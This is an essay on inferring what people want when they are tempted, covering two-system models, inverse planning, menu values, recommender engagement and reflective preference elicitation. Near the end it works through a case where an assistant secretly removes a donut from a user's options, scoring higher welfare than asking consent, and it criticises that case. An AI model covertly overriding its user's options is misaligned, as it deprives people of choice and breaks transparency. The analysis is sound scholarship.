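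In another of their experiments, people who explained single walks in their own words mentioned mistaken beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. Someone who walks past one donut shop and stops at another may not have known that the first was open. Peysakhovich's agents know the whole grid, so his method would have to attribute any such mistake to rewards or slips.

More recent work estimates biases in much larger problems, but holds the rewards fixed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan using only the objects they notice, and uses their actions to estimate which objects they tend to overlook. The method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each.

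Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice if they added a reward for driving on ice. Even after they fitted this reward, the discount factor and the amount of noise, the modelled driver behaved more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. In the donut grid, by contrast, a rational actor with a penalty on each tempting square reproduces the naive agent's route exactly. Whether a bias can be mistaken for a preference therefore depends on the bias and on which rewards the analyst allows. Banerjee and colleagues left the joint estimation of rewards and attention to future work, and they have not yet tested their method on human drivers.

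Two papers from 2026 raise further complications. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people who are still learning, and notes that earlier methods, including that of Evans and colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays fixed. Peysakhovich makes the same assumption, although he acknowledges that both systems learn constantly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which deals with human feedback used to train AI models, criticises methods that set one level of rationality for a whole scenario, because such methods also discount the responses of people who avoided the bias.

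### Checking a fitted model

An analyst with real data should fit several rival models, including a hyperbolic discounter and a rational actor who dislikes particular places. The two-system model reduces to a rational actor when ψr1 is zero everywhere, so it will always fit at least as well as the rational-actor model if both have the same set of possible rewards. It is fairer to compare how well each model predicts walks that the analyst left out of the fitting.

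The analyst should also repeat the fit with different discount factors. Rawat and Rust observe that economists, too, often assume the discount factor instead of estimating it. If system 2 is inferred to dislike donuts when γ1 is set to 0.6 but to like them when it is set to 0.3, the data so far aren't enough to determine what the person wants on reflection.

A change in the environment can distinguish between models that fit the earlier behaviour equally well. If the donut shop closes, a person who was avoiding temptation can take the direct route to the juice bar, while someone who dislikes that street will still take the longer one. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes a single reward function and exponential discounting, so an analyst using a two-system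 model can't rely on it.

Testing the dieter at a longer delay would be enough to show that a γ1 of 0.3 is wrong. The analyst who assumed that value would predict a donut at every delay, since both systems appear to prefer it. But the dieter usually takes the kale when offered a binding choice two periods ahead.

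## Using the inferred goals to help the person

Peysakhovich warns that a designer who mistakes a dual-system agent for a rational one may intervene in ways that leave the person worse off. He doesn't simulate an intervention, but he gives one example, in which rational-actor IRL has inferred that the dieter likes donuts and the designer must decide whether the dieter would prefer a donut or nothing. The paper doesn't calculate how much harm the donut would do, though its model could be used to do so.

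### The cost of a donut within reach

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation, which Peysakhovich includes as a special case of his model, puts a value on a menu, meaning the set of options from which a person will later choose. In the notation of Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. Here u is what an option is worth to the person when it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + v, then loses the v of the most tempting thing on the menu, whether or not they picked it. Setting u = r2 and v = ψr1 gives Peysakhovich's model of a single choice. If having nothing is worth 0 to both systems, the dieter's menus have these values:

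| Menu | ψ = 1.5 | ψ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kale only | Eats kale: 1 | Eats kale: 1 |
| Kale or donut | Eats kale: −0.5 | Eats donut: −1 |
| Donut or nothing | Eats donut: −1 | Eats donut: −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A designer who offers a donut to someone who would otherwise eat nothing therefore lowers that person's welfare from 0 to −1. The loss is larger if the person would otherwise eat kale. At ψ = 1.5 they still eat the kale, but resisting the donut lowers their welfare by 1.5. At ψ = 5 they eat the donut, and their welfare falls by 2.

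Adding a good option does not always help. At ψ = 1.5, adding kale to a menu of donut or nothing raises the menu's value from −1 to −0.5, because the kale makes it worthwhile for the dieter to resist the donut. At ψ = 5, adding kale makes no difference. Encouraging the dieter to resist is worse. If an assistant that estimates ψ at 5 persuades the dieter to refuse a donut that is still available, the dieter ends up with −5. Removing the donut before the dieter faces it gives 0.

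So the assistant should change the options early. But if it asks the dieter's permission, system 1 resists the request too, and overcoming that resistance has a control cost that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula leaves out. For a donut t periods away, this control cost is 5 × 0.6ᵗ, while the harm to system 2 from eating the donut is 0.99ᵗ. The dieter therefore agrees only if the donut is at least four periods away, and would refuse a request made the night before.

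### Two measures of welfare

These figures are system 2's reward, r2, minus control costs. Counting r2 alone would sometimes give a different result. When the assistant persuades the dieter to refuse the donut at ψ = 5, r2 rises from −1 to 0, but the net reward falls from −1 to −5. When someone puts a donut beside the kale at ψ = 1.5, the dieter still eats the kale, so r2 stays at 1, but the net reward falls by 1.5.

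Peysakhovich doesn't settle which of these measures is welfare. His assumption that system 2's utility is the true one suggests r2, but elsewhere he writes of the agent's "overall utility", and the agent's choices maximise the net figure. We can't tell which measure is right by observing choices, because both are consistent with the same behaviour. The answer depends on whether the control cost is something the person suffers, such as effort or distraction, or only a way of describing why they give in.

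In a laboratory experiment relevant to this question, Toussaert gave 120 people a tedious task. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second, and at five unpredictable moments had to type in the last number they had seen, for $2 per correct answer. They could be tempted to read a strange personal story by someone else in the room, but if they read it, they would be paid for only four of the five answers. Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, or a free choice during the task.

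About 36 percent ranked no access first, free choice second and guaranteed access last. This matches the dieter's ranking at ψ = 1.5, where kale alone is best, a choice between kale and a donut is second, and a donut alone is worst. The figure falls to 23 percent when counting only people whose willingness to spend money or extra time matched that ranking. Only 2.5 percent had the ranking of the dieter at ψ = 5, who expects to give in and so sees no difference between having a choice and having only the donut.

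Toussaert assigned menus partly at random, so she could observe people who had wanted no access but got a free choice. Of the 27 with the first ranking, only one read the story. An analyst who saw only their behaviour would find no sign of a problem, yet they had preferred not to have the option. There is some evidence that having the option hurt people's attention, since 52 percent of participants without access answered all five prompts correctly, against 32 percent of those with a free choice. After adjusting for people's rankings, the difference was only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to detect modest effects. The result gives some support to counting control costs, at least when they take the form of lost attention.

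About a third of the participants ranked the free choice first, which is also a reason not to remove temptations from everyone. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory rules out that preference, because under it combining two menus can never produce one that is better than both.

### Why longer sessions can mean lower welfare

Recommender systems choose menus for people. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The platform in their model also aims only to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

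The user sees one item after another. Each is worth v̄ to system 2 on average, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q, and once it loses interest it gets nothing from further items. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and when it does, the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. If the user visits at all, the expected session length and welfare are

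length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.8. System 2 then wants five items on average and gains 2.5 from them. If p is 0, the user leaves at that point. If p is 0.5, the average session grows to six items and welfare falls to 1.5. If the platform instead held system 2's interest for longer, with q at 5/6 and p at 0, the average session would also grow to six items, but welfare would rise to 3. The two changes look the same in the platform's data on session length.

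If the platform can change only p, it will keep raising p. At p = 5/7, sessions average 7.5 items and welfare is zero. The platform sees engagement climb steadily up to that point, but if p goes any higher, users quit "cold turkey" because system 2, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it.

More compelling content can be better for the person, because the items that appeal to system 1 may also be better. Suppose that v̄ rises with p, as 1.5 + 0.8p. Welfare then grows from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero by the time p reaches about 0.86, when sessions average almost eleven items. A platform that maximised engagement would therefore help the person at first but later make them much worse off.

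Kleinberg and colleagues leave out the cost of self-control. In their model, system 2 can't override system 1 during a session, so the harm comes entirely from time the user would rather have spent elsewhere. They also assume that users can estimate what a visit is worth. Someone who underestimates p would keep visiting a platform that makes them worse off, and never signal the problem by quitting.

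### Separating engagement from value

Field studies suggest that what users engage with differs from what they value. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used a pre-registered audit to compare Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed in reverse chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the angry and partisan content, but might have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

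Snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects algorithms that learn from behaviour. They audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India: the News Feed, where people react to friends' posts fairly automatically, and "People You May Know", where they choose friends more deliberately. They found that the News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

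The racial gap remained after the researchers accounted for what users said they wanted to see, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, although the News Feed's rankings tended to agree with those wishes. The two algorithms presumably differ in other ways too, so the comparison alone can't show that automatic behaviour caused the bias.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) argues that such algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict their behaviour. To infer these states, a designer needs types of data that depend on the two systems in different proportions. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) uses ratings and choices. It gives each item an enrichment u, its value to the user, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and ratings, but the paper assumes that enrichment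 has more weight in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate than when they choose.

Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, with temptation making up the rest. These are typical values in their simulations. If an item scores C on choice and F on rating, its enrichment is (3F − C)/2. A silly video with C = 6 and F = 2 has an enrichment of 0, and a documentary with C = 1.5 and F = 4.5 has an enrichment of 6. The ratings take the place of the difference in discount factors in Peysakhovich's method, and the result depends just as much on getting the weights right.

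Anwar and colleagues recommend the item that gives the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. This may not be the most enriching item, because people may not choose that one. One of them once rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. For someone who would otherwise be gambling online, the best recommendation might be a popular science show. For a student who ought to be studying, it might be something dull enough that they go back to work. As in the dieter's case, an extra recommendation can do harm, but in this model only if the user chooses it.

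Their method gave users more enrichment than rankings based on clicks or ratings, both in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and passed over, so the test used simulated choices. It also assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. The tests show that the method works for users who behave as the model assumes.

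Platforms could use return visits instead of ratings. According to Anwar and colleagues, Agarwal and coauthors treat the probability that a user comes back as a sign of long-term satisfaction. This makes sense if system 2 decides whether to visit, as in the model with p and q. But in that model a user comes back whenever a visit is worth more than zero, so a platform can't tell a gain of 2.5 from a gain of 0.1 unless the user's alternatives vary. Also, when people open an app out of habit, system 2 hasn't decided to visit.

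### Asking people what they want

Peysakhovich had argued for asking people directly before he wrote the two-system paper. In a 2015 New York Times essay, *How Not to Drown in Numbers*, he and Seth Stephens-Davidowitz wrote that the things we can measure are never exactly what we care about, and that raising one easily measured number doesn't help people choose well. They proposed adding surveys and human judgment, which they called small data. Renee Ho, summarising the essay, gives the example of Facebook, which supplemented likes, clicks and comments by asking users whether they wanted to see a post in their News Feed, and why.

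People can answer a survey as hastily as they click, so some researchers try to make them reflect first. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system in which people comment on examples of an artificial agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features they care about, suggests others they might consider, and asks for their response. A language model then uses the conversation to predict how they would judge new cases.

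In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was being respectful. Predictions of their judgments had a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 59 percent without the reflective dialogue. In another study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy rose from 53 to 65 percent. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's answers reached 79 percent in the second study.

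Several participants changed their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. They also labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so part of the gain may reflect views they got from it. Blair and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they think people construct preferences in unfamiliar situations rather than recall existing ones. But this is awkward for the two-system model, because there may be no fixed r2 to recover if system 2's rewards depend on the conversation that elicits them.

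People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices between hypothetical emails, choosing which one they would rather have AI help them draft. On average, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, narrowly ahead of effort, but effort affected their choices most and urgency had no measurable effect. A rule based on their stated rankings predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, fewer than a rule that weighted all factors equally (58.9 percent) or one based on their behaviour (61.3 percent).

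Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of asking. However, the differences are small, and the behavioural rule had an advantage because its weights came from the participants' own choices. More importantly, they judge each rule by how well it predicts choices, which assumes that the choices reveal what people want. Someone who hands over every laborious email might, on reflection, prefer to write the difficult ones personally and get help only when time is short. In that case the stated ranking would be the better guide to what the person wants, and it would predict their choices poorly because they were giving in to temptation.

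### Whether system 2 is the true self

All of this help is aimed at system 2's goals, on the assumption that those are the goals to serve. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to a more general form of this assumption, common in behavioural economics, in which a person is an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They see no good reason to believe that someone who stopped making mistakes would have consistent preferences. In Peysakhovich's model, system 2's reward function, r2, is consistent because he defines it as fixed. Even if the model fit a person's behaviour well, that wouldn't show that the person endorses r2.

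Sometimes the impulse is also the better guide. Peysakhovich cites a theory that cooperation comes from a system 1 that has learned social habits, while system 2 calculates what is in the person's own interest. The evidence for it is weak, but if it holds for some people, an assistant that sided with their system 2 would help them be selfish. Similarly, if someone has planned a dangerously strict diet, the hunger that makes them break it does them good, and an assistant that hid the food would harm them.

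These cases show why it is risky to give an assistant the power to remove options. Its estimate of r2 may be wrong, and even when it is right, the model assigns no value to people deciding for themselves. Suppose again that ψ is 5 and the donut is four periods away. Net welfare is −0.96 if the assistant does nothing, −0.65 if it removes the donut with the dieter's consent, and 0 if it removes it in secret. Consent scores lower than secrecy because consenting has a control cost, so a designer who maximised net welfare would have the assistant remove the donut without asking. Counting r2 alone makes the two equally good, which still gives the designer no reason to ask.

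Defenders of the assumption can reply that a designer needs some standard of welfare. A feed must put posts in some order, and ordering them by clicks favours whichever system does the clicking. The law already requires some professionals to look beyond their clients' momentary choices. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that fiduciaries such as doctors, lawyers and trustees owe duties of loyalty and care because they hold power over people who can't give every instruction in advance. An AI system with such duties would have to assess its users' best interests. It would therefore need some standard, but not necessarily system 2's. Other scholars have proposed that AI assistants should have transparent objectives and adequately seek the user's input, and secretly removing the donut would violate both duties.

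Another reply is that people choose restrictions for themselves, as Schilbach's rickshaw drivers did, so an assistant that supplies them is following their own wishes. But demand looks modest outside experiments. According to *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, there is "arguably not much" evidence of it in the field. People make New Year's resolutions and join gyms, but behavioural economists created most of the formal schemes, and stickK, one of the best known, had recorded only 424,000 commitments. Toussaert cites an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 percent of participants wanted a commitment when it was free and almost nobody did when it cost 25 cents.

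People may have a use for commitments even when demand for them is low. The dieter with ψ = 5 would benefit from giving up tomorrow's donut but refuses to. The same dieter would accept the offer if it came four days ahead. A designer could test this by varying how early the offer comes. If more people accept when the temptation is further off, that would support the model and give the assistant a way to help without overruling anyone. The assistant would still have to check whether people were later glad they had accepted, because acceptance alone, as with the gym contracts, is an unreliable sign of what people want.
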